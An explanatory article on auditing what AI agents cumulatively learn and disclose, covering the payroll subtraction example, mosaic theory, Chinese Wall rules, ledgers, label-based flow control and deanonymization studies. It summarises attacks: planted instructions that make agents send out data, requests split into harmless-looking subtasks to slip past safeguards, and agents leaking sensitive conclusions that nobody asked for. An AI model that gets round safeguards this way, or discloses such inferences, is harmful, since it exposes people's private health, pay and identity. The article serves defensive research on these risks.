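# Cumulative query auditing and inference control for AI agents

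## What cumulative query auditing is and how it applies to AI agents

Cumulative query auditing is a method of protecting confidential information from a party that may ask some questions about it but not others. A component called the auditor records everything the party has learned from the system. Before the system releases another answer, the auditor checks whether that answer, combined with the record, would reveal a fact the party must not have. The method comes from the statistical databases of the 1970s, which gave researchers totals and averages over census or hospital records while keeping each person's entry secret. Developers are now adapting it for AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read documents, query databases and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

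Suppose a company lets an agent ask for payroll totals but not for individual salaries. The agent asks for the total pay of a team of twelve and gets $960,000. It then asks for the total without one member and gets $888,000. The company's rule allows both queries because each asks only for a total, but subtracting the second answer from the first reveals that the person left out earns $72,000.

A rule that checks each query separately cannot stop this. A minimum group size of ten, for example, would allow both queries, since groups of twelve and eleven both pass. An auditor with the $960,000 on record can do the subtraction before the agent does and withhold the other total. Which total it withholds depends on the order of the queries. If the agent had asked about the eleven first, the auditor would have released that total and refused the one for the twelve.

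### Queries, releases and disclosures

Most of the vocabulary comes from database security. A query is any request for information, such as searching a database or opening a file. A release is what the system provides in response, and the recipient is the party whose knowledge the auditor is meant to limit. The protected fact is what the recipient must not learn, whether by being told it or by working it out. The ledger is the auditor's lasting record of what each recipient has asked for, received and failed to get. Aggregation means combining items that the recipient is allowed to have individually, like the two payroll totals. Inference means using those items to reach a conclusion that appears in none of them, like the $72,000.

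A fact is always protected from particular recipients. *Security-Control Methods for Statistical Databases*, Adam and Wortmann's 1989 survey of the early work, describes a hospital database in which physicians may read a patient's whole record but statistical researchers may get only counts and averages. It can be hard to decide who counts as one recipient. If two employees each ask for one payroll total and then share the results, a ledger that tracks them separately shows no problem with either. Adam and Wortmann list this kind of cooperation among the weaknesses of controls that compare only a single user's successive queries.

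Their hospital example also shows that disclosure can be exact or partial. A malicious researcher knows that Mr. X is 42 and works for the ABC company. The researcher asks how many 42-year-old male patients work there, and the answer is one, so that patient must be Mr. X. The researcher then asks how many of those patients have a diagnosis of schizophrenia. If the answer is one, the researcher has learned Mr. X's diagnosis. This is exact disclosure, in which the recipient can determine the protected value with certainty. If the answer is zero, the researcher has only ruled out one diagnosis, which is partial disclosure. Under Adam and Wortmann's definition for numbers such as incomes, partial disclosure occurs when the variance of the recipient's best estimate (a measure of how widely it may stray) falls below a threshold that the database administrator sets.

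The researcher needed to know Mr. X's age and employer beforehand. Such background knowledge, meaning whatever the recipient knows from sources the auditor does not record, can turn a partial disclosure into an exact one. In the payroll example, suppose the agent's second query leaves out two people instead of one and returns $810,000. The two therefore earn $150,000 together. Someone who knows that nobody at the company earns less than $60,000 can infer that each of them earns between $60,000 and $90,000. If the recipient is one of the two and earns $78,000, they can infer that the other earns exactly $72,000. The releases are the same in both cases, so an auditor with only a ledger of releases cannot tell which recipient can work out an exact salary.

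Statistics can expose individuals even without a clever attacker. Adam and Wortmann repeat an account of a list that the US Census Bureau reportedly gave the American Medical Association in 1963. It covered 188 doctors in Illinois, broken down into more than two dozen categories and then by specialty and area. With so few doctors spread across so many cells, individuals could be identified.

*Query Auditing*, a set of lecture slides by Shmatikov, describes the problem as testing whether the answer to a new query, combined with the answers already given, reveals something. Online auditing applies this test to each query before the answer goes out, while offline auditing applies it to a finished collection of queries and answers, and so detects a breach after it has happened. A company can use an offline audit to decide whom to notify or which rule to change, but the audit cannot undo the disclosure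 of a salary. Researchers have worked out query auditing algorithms for many cases involving sums, counts and similar statistics, but the test is much harder to carry out for the documents and messages that agents handle.

### The mosaic effect

The mosaic effect occurs when items that look harmless individually reveal a protected fact when combined. The name comes from intelligence work and from litigation under the Freedom of Information Act, the US law that lets anyone request government records. *MosaicLeaks* (2026), a study of leakage by AI research agents, cites a 2005 article by the legal scholar David Pozen for the term. The U.S. Department of Justice's *FOIA Guide, 2004 Edition* traces the idea in American courts to a 1980 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

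That case, *Halperin v. CIA*, concerned intelligence, but a district court soon applied the reasoning to medical information. In 1982 it let the Navy withhold the total quantities of prescription drugs it had supplied to the doctor's office that serves Congress. The records named no patients, but the court accepted that a reader who knew what each drug is for could still learn intimate details of their care, as the U.S. Department of Justice reported while an appeal was pending. Combining totals for a small group with ordinary medical knowledge is very close to the hospital researcher's method.

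The rules for classified information now include this principle. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Guide to the Freedom of Information Act*, Executive Order 13,526 lets officials classify a compilation of unclassified items if it reveals an additional association or relationship that merits secrecy and that no single item reveals. Courts have gone further by also considering what the public already knows. A Department of Justice training deck gives the example of a log in which each tracking number includes a date and a place abbreviation. Neither the entries nor the log as a whole is classified, but a citizen could combine them with public information to work out classified information.

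The mosaic theory, in a passage quoted by Just Security, holds that scattered pieces of information with little or no use by themselves can become significant in combination. In a 2005 radio interview, WNYC Studios' *Sum of its parts*, Pozen objected that this reasoning has no natural limit, since almost any item becomes more dangerous beside some other item. An agency that invokes unknown adversaries and unknown combinations is also nearly impossible to rebut. Pozen's worst example was *North Jersey Media v. Ashcroft*, in which the government closed a whole class of deportation hearings on mosaic grounds without examining what any individual hearing might reveal. Pozen contrasted this with *Gerstein v. Department of Justice*, where the court examined the government's claim of danger, found it too weak, and ordered the release of summary statistics on certain FBI search warrants.

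The same objection applies to software. An auditor that refuses whenever a combination might reveal something could refuse nearly everything, and nobody could show that it was wrong. The payroll auditor avoids this problem because it can state which two totals reveal which salary. How far a document auditor can identify inferences this specifically is a good test of whether it is detecting aggregation or refusing just because aggregation is possible.

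### The agent as recipient and the agent as channel

With AI agents, "recipient" can mean either the agent or the person it answers, and this ambiguity causes much confusion. In the payroll example, the agent is the recipient, so it may see totals but must not learn an individual salary. In another arrangement, the agent needs the full payroll table to do its job, and it answers questions from a manager who may see only totals. The manager is then the recipient, and the agent is a channel that may know the salary but must not pass it on.

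Sensitive data that an agent can access may leak even if the agent is not supposed to disclose it. *Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026), a survey of privacy in agents, describes some of the ways this can happen. Instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page can make an agent send out whatever it can reach, and notes saved while serving one user can be shown to another. Search terms, database queries, messages to other agents and the arguments passed to outside services can also carry sensitive data to someone who never sees the final answer. *MosaicLeaks* examines the web searches an agent makes while it works with a company's private documents, which can leak information to an outside observer whom neither the user nor the agent was addressing.

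*PrivacyPeek* (2026) scores what an agent acquires separately from what it discloses. In one task, an agent needs only a customer's loyalty balance and aggregate delivery status. If it also retrieves item-level purchases that include prenatal vitamins or maternity clothing, the benchmark counts an excess acquisition, even though no record states that the customer is probably pregnant. The benchmark then checks the agent's answers for disclosure of the pregnancy. An agent could fail on acquisition and pass on disclosure, and whether that is acceptable depends on which party the fact was protected from.

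AI tutors are a clear example of how protected information can leak through an agent. A tutor must be able to solve a problem without giving the learner the solution. Muttineni, Narayan and David (2026), in *Leaks by Installments*, point out that a learner can still get it by opening a new session, rewording the problem, or asking for a worked solution to the same problem with different numbers. They propose keeping a ledger for each learner, which the system checks before every reply to compute which steps the learner could now derive. In a simulation of 3,000 problems, this cut leakage through the variants with different numbers from 100% to 10.6%.

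That ledger records what the learner has received, and recording what the tutor knows would add nothing. When the agent itself must not learn a salary, the log must record what the agent reads, because a log of its answers would miss everything it read and did not mention. In the channel case, judging the manager by a log of the agent's reading would mean assuming that the manager knows the whole payroll.

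### What an agent changes

A large language model is a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and write code. A tool call is a request the model writes for another program to do something, such as search a database or send an email. The context is the text the model receives as input at a given step, including its instructions, the conversation so far and the results of its tool calls. Agent memory is a store outside the context where the agent saves notes in one session and retrieves them in another.

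People wrote the queries that older statistical databases answered, but an AI agent writes its own. If a user asks how the team's pay compares with last year's, the agent may request a dozen totals that no one reviews, and two of them may together reveal someone's salary even though no one was looking for it. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, a paper from the enterprise AI company Kamiwaza AI, Tallam (2026) stresses that such failures can happen without an attacker, though attackers can also exploit them. Tallam cites an attack that splits a request into harmless-looking subtasks that together violate policy, which succeeded 71% of the time across 14 enterprise scenarios.

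An agent can also combine text from sources with different formats and owners. *Profiling for Pennies* (2026) gives the example of an anonymous social media account. One post shows an acceptance email from a 2025 security conference, with the personal details masked, and says the paper is the user's first. Another praises the food near campus, and the platform displays the city. The conference's public list of accepted papers gives affiliations and the order of authors. An agent that reads all three can narrow down who the user is, even though each source is harmless on its own and no table links them. A person could always have done this in an afternoon, but an agent makes it possible with little effort.

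Memory lengthens the period over which an agent can combine information. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests agents on sensitive relations that arise only when records from different sessions are combined. Removing the cues that connected the records reduced disclosure even when the service, site and date stayed visible, which suggests that the risk came more from the link between records than from their details. Remembered information may also prompt further disclosures, which are then remembered too. In a pilot with eight participants, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that personal attributes became inferable mostly while the agent had access to memory. Sessions with memory contained about four times as many mentions of those attributes, although a sample this small can show the direction of an effect but hardly its size. Users left most of the mentions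 uncorrected.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) tested whether leaks build up gradually in 970 runs of systems in which several agents exchange messages, and found no evidence of sustained accumulation. Mean disclosure in the agents' behavior, excluding their tool use, rose from 0.020 at the first turn to 0.321 by the twentieth, but 188 of the 311 first-time disclosures came between the first turn and the third. When secrets leak that early, checking each message may prevent many of the leaks that a ledger of past disclosures would. However, 69 disclosures, more than a fifth of the total, came between the tenth turn and the twentieth, and these results don't cover leaks across separate sessions.

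The last change is that an agent draws conclusions nobody asked for. A database that returns two totals leaves the subtraction to the reader, whereas a language model may do it in passing and put the salary in a summary. Tallam notes that the function combining the sources is now a neural network whose behavior no one has formally specified, that the set of sources may not be known in advance, and that the person who receives the result may not know what went into it. (The terms vary here. Tallam speaks of "aggregation inference" for the whole problem, while Lahjouji and Colaco keep "inference" for what follows from a single response and call the rest "compositional leakage".)

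The central question is whether an auditor can detect aggregation before the recipient makes the inference. It can for two payroll totals, but Tallam considers the general problem unsolved for an agent reading mail, files and web pages. The problem is hard because the auditor has to make the forbidden inference first, often without knowing what else the recipient knows. If the agent itself is the recipient, the auditor also has to make it before the text enters the agent's context.

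The builder of such an auditor must first name the protected facts and decide what the ledger records, then choose where in the agent's work to place the check. The next step is to choose a method for working out what the record reveals. Numerical answers allow exact calculation, though a refusal can itself reveal the secret. Facts and text require rules of inference, noise and a budget that cap the total leakage, or a language model that judges the accumulated record. The builder must then test the auditor, counting both the secrets it lets out and the harmless answers it blocks.

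## Naming the protected facts and recording what has been seen

An auditor compares a record with a policy, so its builder has to write both in a form that software can use. "Do not leak confidential information" is not enough, because it doesn't specify which conclusions to look for. The policy's form also limits what the auditor can calculate later, and some forms allow very little.

### Four forms of policy

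The most precise kind of policy names a protected value, such as one employee's salary. The auditor can then test for exact disclosure by checking whether the answers on the ledger leave only one possible value. In the payroll example, this happens once the totals for twelve people and for eleven of them have both been released. The test gives a yes or no and needs no judgment, but it doesn't detect approximate disclosure. A recipient who has narrowed the salary to between $71,900 and $72,100 has not determined it exactly, so the auditor would have released every answer used to reach that range.

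A limit on estimation deals with this. The builder might decide that no recipient may narrow a salary to a range of less than $40,000. The auditor then calculates the range of values consistent with the record. In the earlier example of two people with a joint total of $150,000 and a pay floor of $60,000, the possible values for each salary span only $30,000, so the auditor refuses to release the total. It would release the total if the limit were $20,000. However, the builder must now make an assumption about what the recipient already knows. If the auditor didn't account for the $60,000 floor, it would calculate a range from zero to $150,000 and release the total.

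Another option is to forbid a combination of items, for example a project's budget, site and start date. If the ledger shows that a recipient has two of them, the auditor blocks the third. This is quick and works for any kind of document because the auditor draws no inferences; whoever wrote the list had to draw them beforehand. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a system called Bounded Agents that keeps a session history and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one action at a time. If it decided on two requests at once, both could pass because neither would be on the record yet.

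The loosest form of policy describes a class of conclusions in words, such as "whether a customer is pregnant". It covers evidence that nobody thought of when writing the policy, which the other forms handle badly. But the auditor needs either written rules of inference or a language model's judgment to decide whether, for example, a purchase of prenatal vitamins supports the conclusion. Zhou and Zhang point out that rules translated from such a description are correct only if they preserve the restriction that the policy's writer intended.

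### The Chinese Wall

The best-known rule about combinations is the Chinese Wall policy, which Brewer and Nash proposed in 1989 for people in finance and consulting who advise competing companies. *The Chinese Wall Policy*, a University of Texas lecture, explains it in three levels. Each file contains information about only one company, all the files about a company form a group, and the groups of competing companies form a conflict class. Ford, Chrysler and GM might make up one class, and several banks another.

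A consultant may read any company's file first. After reading a Ford file, she can read more Ford files and the files of one bank, but she can no longer read anything about GM or Chrysler. The rule is that a person may read a file if they have already read something about the same company, or if they have read nothing from that company's conflict class. Sandhu describes this in *The Chinese Wall Lattice* as a mixture of free choice and mandatory control. A fixed list of permissions cannot implement this rule, because two consultants with the same job can ask for the same GM file and get different answers if one of them read about Ford last month.

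However, writing can leak information between competitors even when everyone follows the reading rule. Suppose Ana advises Ford and Bank of America, while Ben advises GM and Bank of America. If Ana copies Ford's figures into a Bank of America file, Ben can read them there and will then know about two competing carmakers. Brewer and Nash guarded against this by heavily restricting writing. According to Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, a person in their model can get write access to only one object, and only early on. An agent that constantly writes notes, drafts and messages could hardly work under such a rule. Kessler relaxes it and lets the conflicts change as information moves. In the example, this would mean a new wall between Ben and the Bank of America file.

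The original model has other weaknesses. According to *Chinese Wall Security Policy Model*, Lin found a major flaw in the model's proof the same year the model was published. Sorting companies into classes also works only if two companies that each conflict with a third always conflict with each other, and they may not. For example, a bank may compete with an insurer, and the insurer with a travel company that sells insurance, although the bank and the travel company do not compete.

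The Chinese Wall appeals to auditors because it requires only a list of the companies each recipient has read about. Access doesn't depend on what the files contain, so a consultant who reads even Ford's canteen menu is barred from GM's files, but one who reads only Ford's files can combine them to infer any secret they jointly reveal.

A human consultant cannot forget a file on request, but a developer can start a new copy of an agent with an empty context and no saved notes, and that copy has not read about Ford. If the agent is the recipient, the record can reasonably start again from nothing. It should not restart if the recipient is the person reading the agent's answers, because that person has still seen them.

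### Classification by compilation

Under Executive Order 13,526 of 2009, US officials may classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they show something that merits classification and that no single item shows. For example, ten unclassified shipping notices that each give a date and a port might together show that a military unit is moving. If that movement merits classification, an official may classify the set while each notice stays unclassified by itself. This rule fits the mosaic effect much better than the Chinese Wall does, because harmless combinations remain available. But it takes more work, because an official has to identify the association before anyone can protect it, and an auditor can only enforce decisions that people have already made.

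People cannot decide for every combination of items whether it is dangerous. Thirty items contain 4,060 possible sets of three and 142,506 possible sets of five. A reviewer who spent one minute on each set of five would need about 2,375 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work. With 200 items, which an agent can read in an afternoon, there are more than 2.5 billion sets of five. Faster computers help only with looking up decisions that people have already made. When the thirtieth item comes up for release, a computer can check the 23,751 sets of five that include it in moments, but someone must already have decided which of those sets are dangerous.

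It is more practical to write rules about kinds of items than about individual items. For example, the rule "No recipient may hold the employer, specialty and city of the same anonymous person" applies to every document that contains those details, including documents nobody has found yet. The Chinese Wall also uses rules about kinds of items. If three carmakers have 100 files each, a single conflict class forbids 30,000 pairs of files. Probably very few of those pairs would reveal anything, so a rule this broad produces many false blocks. Tallam says any multi-agent system must be able to express and enforce limits on combinations, but does not propose a language for writing them.

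### What goes into the ledger

The auditor can't apply the policy without a record of what each recipient has already received. A log of final answers doesn't contain enough information for this, so the ledger needs at least the following entries.

| Entry | What the auditor stores | What it would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Query | The exact request, with its filters and search terms | Which twelve people a payroll total covered |
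| Answer | Everything released, including edits, deletions and tool calls | Facts that an action gives away |
| Refusal | The blocked request and the reply the recipient got | What the recipient can infer from the refusal |
| Recipient | The agent, and the person it is acting for | Two totals that one manager collects through two agents |
| Time | When each release happened and which permissions then applied | Whether a value was current and the access valid |
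| Derived data | Summaries and drafts, with links to their sources | A salary that survives in a summary after the payroll file is gone |
| Memory write | Notes the agent saves, and each later use of them | A fact that comes back in another session |

The term "answer" needs a broad definition because an agent can disclose a fact without writing it. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) demonstrate an attack in which someone shares a page of true and invented health records and asks the agent to clean it up. The agent writes nothing sensitive, but it reveals the true entries by leaving them in place. In another attack, the request arrives through one channel and the disclosure leaves through a different one, so a consent check that follows a single session does not connect the two. Against an agent with a strict consent procedure in its prompt, their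 three attacks extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for earlier attacks.

*Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) describes a system that tracks how sensitive a session has become and revokes the session when one of three guards fires. This helps during a session, but the recipient still knows what they learned after it ends, so the auditor needs a ledger that is organized by recipient and lasts as long as that knowledge. The ledger that Muttineni and colleagues proposed for AI tutors follows the learner for this reason.

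Identifying the recipient can be hard when agents pass tasks to each other. Tallam would have the record show who started the task and what they had permission to see, which agent delegated to which, what each agent accessed, and who combined the results. A reviewer should be able to judge the whole workflow from this record without running it again. Tallam also reports that the software on one company's AI platform sometimes failed to tie a user's session to the right workspace. It then silently fell back to a general login, so the user was still logged in but no longer confined to that workspace. A ledger fed by that software would have recorded real accesses under the wrong scope. The engineers fixed the fault by making the request fail whenever the session could not be tied to the right workspace.

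### Labels that travel with the data

A ledger can list every file an agent has read without showing which ones went into a particular email. One solution is information-flow control, which attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label wherever the data go. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies this method in a Microsoft system called FIDES.

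A label can be as simple as "public" or "secret". It can also be the set of people who may read the data. In an example from Costa and colleagues, A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another. Only B and C may then read something derived from both:

{A, B, C} ⊔ {B, C, D} = {A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

The symbol ⊔ stands for a join, the least restrictive label that still respects both sources. Before the agent sends a message, FIDES checks the message's recipients against the label and blocks the message if any of them are missing from the label.

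Nobody can say exactly which parts of the context shaped a language model's output, so it is hard to know which labels the output should carry. The cautious rule is to join the labels of everything the model has read, which means labels only become more restrictive. Suppose the agent in the example next reads a file that is open to C and D. Now only C may see what it writes. If it then reads a file open to A and B, nobody may see its output, and it cannot even send a lunch invitation. Security engineers met this problem with a 1969 rule called the high-water mark, under which an unclassified dictionary became secret when someone consulted it while writing a secret report.

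FIDES reduces the problem by keeping restricted data out of the model's context. If a user wants three emails forwarded to a colleague, the agent can fetch them into a named variable and pass the variable to the messaging tool without reading the text, so the label on the context doesn't change. When the agent needs to know something about the contents, a separate model with no tools reads them and replies in a fixed format, such as yes or no. A policy can be more lenient with these replies because each carries little information. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under the same kind of enforcement, and with OpenAI's o1 it completed 16% more.

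A cumulative auditor would still have to count those short replies, because seventeen well-chosen yes-or-no answers can identify any salary below $131,072 to the nearest dollar. FIDES also does not cover indirect flows. An outsider who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer something about the data that led to those calls.

Labels also need a reliable source. Shim and colleagues built a defense called FlowSeal that labels records by where they came from instead of relying on the model to identify sensitive ones. Its checks on every write and share run outside the model's context, so an attacker's messages cannot affect whether they run. Leakage stayed between 0% and 3.3% across their tests, and the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. FlowSeal still uses a language model for one step, comparing the protected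 records with the text the agent is trying to send.

The more serious limitation is that labels do not detect aggregation. If an agent may read both payroll totals, the labels on both include the agent. Their join does too, so the agent may also read the difference between the totals. Similarly, joining two public labels always gives a public label. A join therefore cannot produce classification by compilation, in which two unclassified items make a classified whole. Someone has to add a rule that raises the label for each such combination, which again requires listing the combinations.

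The same gap appears in a system for agent memory. *EP-Mem* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts disclosure labels on stored memories and gives a composite fact an audience no wider than that of any of its parts. The leakage score fell from 0.738 to 0.180, and the accuracy of decisions about who may hear what rose from 22% to 68%. This method keeps a private memory out of a public answer, but it does not help when a friend may hear each of several memories that together reveal something else.

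### Tracing a conclusion to its sources

A dependency graph preserves more detail than a label. Each message, tool call or tool result is a point in the graph, and arrows lead from it to whatever later depended on it. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a monitor built around such a graph. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backward to collect the action's backward slice, which is everything that led to it.

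Suppose one agent reads a payroll file, another summarizes it, and a third writes an email from the summary. The slice for the email includes the payroll file, even though the third agent never opened it. A chronological log would show that someone read the file before the email went out, but not whether the email drew on the file.

PCAS finds the slice with two rules in a logic language called Datalog. Under the first, an event depends on any event with an arrow leading directly to it. Under the second, it also depends on anything with an arrow to something it already depends on, so applying this rule repeatedly reaches sources any number of steps back. A company can then forbid, for example, any outside email that depends on the payroll file. The monitor checks this before the email goes out and does not consult the model, so the check works even if someone has tricked the agent. With 32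 agents running at once, the median decision took less than a millisecond.

Palumbo and colleagues report that PCAS raised policy compliance on six selected customer service tasks from 48% to 93%. These are pass rates from 90 trials with the monitor and 90 without, across three models. A later version of the paper, which calls the system FORGE, reports broader tests with smaller gains. The share of airline tasks that agents completed rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, and the share of retail tasks from 86.3% to 87.4%. Smaller gains are expected, because a monitor can only help when an agent is about to break a rule. On the airline tasks where the monitor blocked at least one action, success rose by 31.1 percentage points. I don't read these figures as evidence about aggregation, since the tasks test whether agents follow a company's customer service rules.

 

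The paper also shows how much creeping labels can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Palumbo and colleagues ran FIDES's label policy inside FORGE on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks in which attackers plant instructions for the agent to find. With only a simple built-in defense, the agent completed 83.7% of the harmless tasks, compared with 33.2% under the label policy and 62.5% under a policy that traced where each part of an action came from. Both policies cut the rate of successful attacks from 14.1% to below 1%. However, the experiment used AgentDojo's own agent, whereas Microsoft's version has variables designed to avoid losing so many tasks.

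*Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) adds probabilities to this kind of graph. Each starting fact gets a probability, and when a result is about to cross a trust boundary, the verifier uses these probabilities to calculate how likely the result is to be sensitive. This might allow a less drastic response to a slightly suspect source, provided that someone can supply believable starting probabilities.

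A dependency graph is not enough to detect aggregation. In PCAS an action usually depends on the latest message in the agent's history, and through it on the earlier ones, so the slice shows what could have influenced the action and may include a lot that did not. The graph also does not contain the inference itself. It can show that an email depends on both payroll totals, but not that the $72,000 in the email is the difference between them. PCAS adds nothing to the graph when it denies an action, so an auditor that needs a history of refusals has to keep one separately.

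### Recipients who pool what they know

All of these methods rely on what the system has recorded, but recipients can learn things in other ways, most simply by talking to each other. An auditor can respond by treating everyone who might share information as one recipient. If it groups the whole payroll department this way, then once one member has the total for twelve people, nobody there can get the total for eleven of them. The auditor runs out of safe answers sooner when the group is larger.

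A compromise is to protect only against small groups. Among 20 employees there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, and the auditor can check the combined record of each, but this does not protect against four people who cooperate. Cooperation is easier to track among agents than among employees, because a system can log the messages agents send each other and trace several agents back to the user who started them, while employees can talk in person without leaving a record. Tracking agents this way works only if they all report to one ledger, or if the agents guarding the data share what they have released.

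### Persistent memory

Memory affects what people go on to disclose, as well as how long an agent keeps it. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure*, whose small human pilot came up earlier, mainly reports a much larger simulation. Its 300 simulated users, each with 24 personal attributes taken from US census records, talked to support agents over 80 sessions. By the later sessions, more of these attributes could be inferred from the record when the agent consulted its memory than when it didn't, and the gap generally kept growing.

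This happened because the agent mentioned or assumed something from an earlier session, and the user confirmed it or let it pass. With memory, 38.1% of responses carried a value forward like this. After the agent's first reply in a session, 18.5% of user messages revealed the value of an attribute with memory, compared with 12.1% without it. When the researchers removed the agent's mentions of an attribute, later disclosures fell by about twice as much as the effect on the user's next message would predict. Refusing to discuss a subject did not protect users either, because the next guess was then more likely to be the sensitive answer, such as having no health insurance, whether or not it was true.

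An auditor that counts only new facts would miss much of this leakage, because the loop often turns an old hint into a definite value. The ledger therefore has to record what the agent brought up from memory and how the user reacted. A simpler remedy, which needs no ledger, is to tell the agent not to state, assume or ask about personal attributes unless the user raised them. This reduced leakage to about the level without memory, and the answers kept most of their quality. Anonymizing what users said, or what the agent stored, reduced quality much more.

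### Facts on the open web

The largest gap is everything a recipient can look up. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews about how people use AI at work, with some identifying details removed. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) tried to identify the 125 scientists interviewed. A language model first picked out the 24 interviews that mentioned published work. An agent with web search then looked for publications that matched each project and rated its confidence in each candidate.

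The agent gave its highest rating in seven cases, and Li confirmed six of them by comparing the interviews with the publications. A match usually narrows the interviewee down to a paper's co-authors, but some of the works were theses, which identify one person because they have a single author. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. The models' safeguards did not prevent the attempts because Li had split the job into steps that looked harmless. Anthropic replied that the participants had consented to the release of their raw transcripts, and called the redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard".

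*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) also reports six confirmed cases among the scientists, though nobody can tell whether they are the same six. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), an agent claimed to identify 11 of 33 scientists, but the transcripts contradicted two of those claims. *AgentDoxx* (2026) extends the search to all 1,250 interviews and reports 43 verified matches, or 3.4%. The dataset does not include the true identities, so the error rates of all these studies remain uncertain. The danger extends beyond interviews. The agent in *Profiling for Pennies* started with little more than a name and an affiliation and built personal profiles that were over 90% accurate, each in under ten minutes and for less than $3.

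Anthropic could not have found the problem by checking a record of its own releases, because each combination paired an interview with a paper on someone else's website. A publisher could run the same search before releasing anything. At Li's prices, testing all 1,250 interviews would cost less than $625. But an interview that passes the test may become identifiable later, when the publisher can no longer take it back. The seventh case probably failed because the scientist's main paper was still under review, and Li expects more interviews to become identifiable as more papers come out.

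### Protecting the ledger

A complete ledger is dangerous to keep. It holds the payroll totals, search terms, agent's notes and refused requests, all sorted by person, so a thief would find most of the information needed to infer the protected facts already put together. The policy can be just as revealing, since anyone who reads a rule against disclosing the company's talks with a particular firm learns that the talks exist.

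How much the ledger must contain depends on the form of the policy. To catch the payroll subtraction, the auditor needs a record of which employees each total covered, but not the totals themselves, because the totals for two groups that differ by one person reveal that person's salary whatever the amounts are. A Chinese Wall auditor needs only the names of companies. Limits on estimation usually require the actual answers, and a policy written in words may require whole documents. Tallam's requirement that a reviewer be able to judge the trace without any other source is another reason to store more.

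Deleting old entries is risky because the recipient may still remember what they contained. An entry should last as long as the fact needs protection, which might be a few years for a salary and a lifetime for a medical diagnosis. The agent should not be able to read the ledger, and the auditor should be careful about quoting from it. When PCAS blocks an action, it tells the agent which conditions failed and suggests what to do instead. This helps when an approval is missing, but if the auditor is protecting a secret, the explanation could help the agent infer the secret.

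## Choosing where to check: before the agent reads or before it answers

Once the auditor has a policy and a ledger, it needs a point in the agent's work where it can block a step. Suppose an employee asks an agent to prepare her travel claim for April and send it to a clerk in the finance department. Her company pays the full fare for rides to clients and half for rides to medical appointments. The agent calls the ride service, which returns dates, fares and addresses, including four rides at $21 each to 40 Grove Street. It then opens the company's list of destinations and rates, which lists 40 Grove Street as a cancer clinic with a 50% rate. Neither source alone shows that she visited a clinic, but together they suggest that she is having cancer treatment. The clerk needs only the amount owed, which is $42.

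### The points where a check can sit

The agent's work on this claim passes through six points where an auditor could step in.

| Point in the task | What the auditor can examine | What it can still prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The task and the ledger | Access to sources the task doesn't need |
| Tool call | The search terms or other details the agent is about to send | Disclosure to the service that would receive them |
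| Tool result | The ride records or the rate list, before the model reads them | The agent holding both halves of the inference |
| Reasoning | Whatever the model writes before it answers | Disclosure to the clerk, though the model may have drawn the conclusion |
| Answer | The exact text meant for the clerk | Disclosure to the clerk |
| Memory write | The note the agent wants to keep | Use of the conclusion in a later session |

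A check on the tool result is a retrieval-side check because it acts before the data reaches the agent. Checks on the answer and on outgoing tool calls are output-side checks. Lahjouji and Colaco advise builders who can adopt only one advanced control to choose information-flow control, the only mechanism in their survey that covers both leaks from combined steps and inference over a session. Information-flow control would help if the agent copied the clinic's name into the claim, but its labels would not stop the agent from combining the rides with the rates, as with the two payroll totals.

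A retrieval-side check can prevent the inference, but it has to predict it. When the ride records arrive, the auditor doesn't know that the agent will open the rate list next. When the list arrives, the auditor must detect that one of its lines explains an address already on the ledger. An output-side check is easier because it can examine the sentence that reveals the illness, but by then the agent has read both the ride records and the rate list and may have inferred the illness.

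Checking the answer is early enough if only the clerk must not learn about the treatment. If the agent must not learn about it either, the check has to happen before the rate list enters the agent's context.

### How often agents state the conclusion

TOP-Bench, a benchmark first released in December 2025 and later revised, tests agents on 1,000 synthetic cases with this structure. Expense reports are one of its twelve families of tasks. In every case, the conclusion must be sensitive, no single tool result may support it, and some combination of results must. The developers based their definition of "sensitive" on 65 laws, regulations and policies, and used a language model to check whether the results supported the conclusion separately and together. The travel claim would pass only if the address alone didn't support the conclusion, since anyone who already knows what is at 40 Grove Street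 doesn't need the rate list.

In each case the model reads a harmless request and descriptions of six tools, then chooses which tools to use. It receives stored results from those tools and writes its answer. Two to five of the tools are essential to the task, and the result from each of these contains one fragment of the sensitive conclusion. One language model judges whether the answer completes the task and whether it states or clearly implies the conclusion, and another reviews these judgments. People who checked a 30% sample agreed with the judgments about 90% of the time.

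The six models completed 98.0% of the tasks and leaked the conclusion in 88.6% of them. Every model leaked it in at least 86%. Leakage rose from 78.7% when the conclusion was split into two fragments to 90.9% with three, 91.4% with four and 93.4% with five. Scattering a fact across more sources evidently did not hide it from these models. The figures don't show that splitting the same fact more finely makes it leak more, because the cases with five fragments concern different facts from the cases with two.

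In one example, GPT-5.4 and Qwen3-32B received the same two results and had to check whether an anonymized record trail matched an identity check. Both reported that they matched, but Qwen3-32B added that a marker in the trail indicated a justice status involving custody and a court outcome, which nobody had asked about. Deleting that explanation would have protected the person and still left a complete answer.

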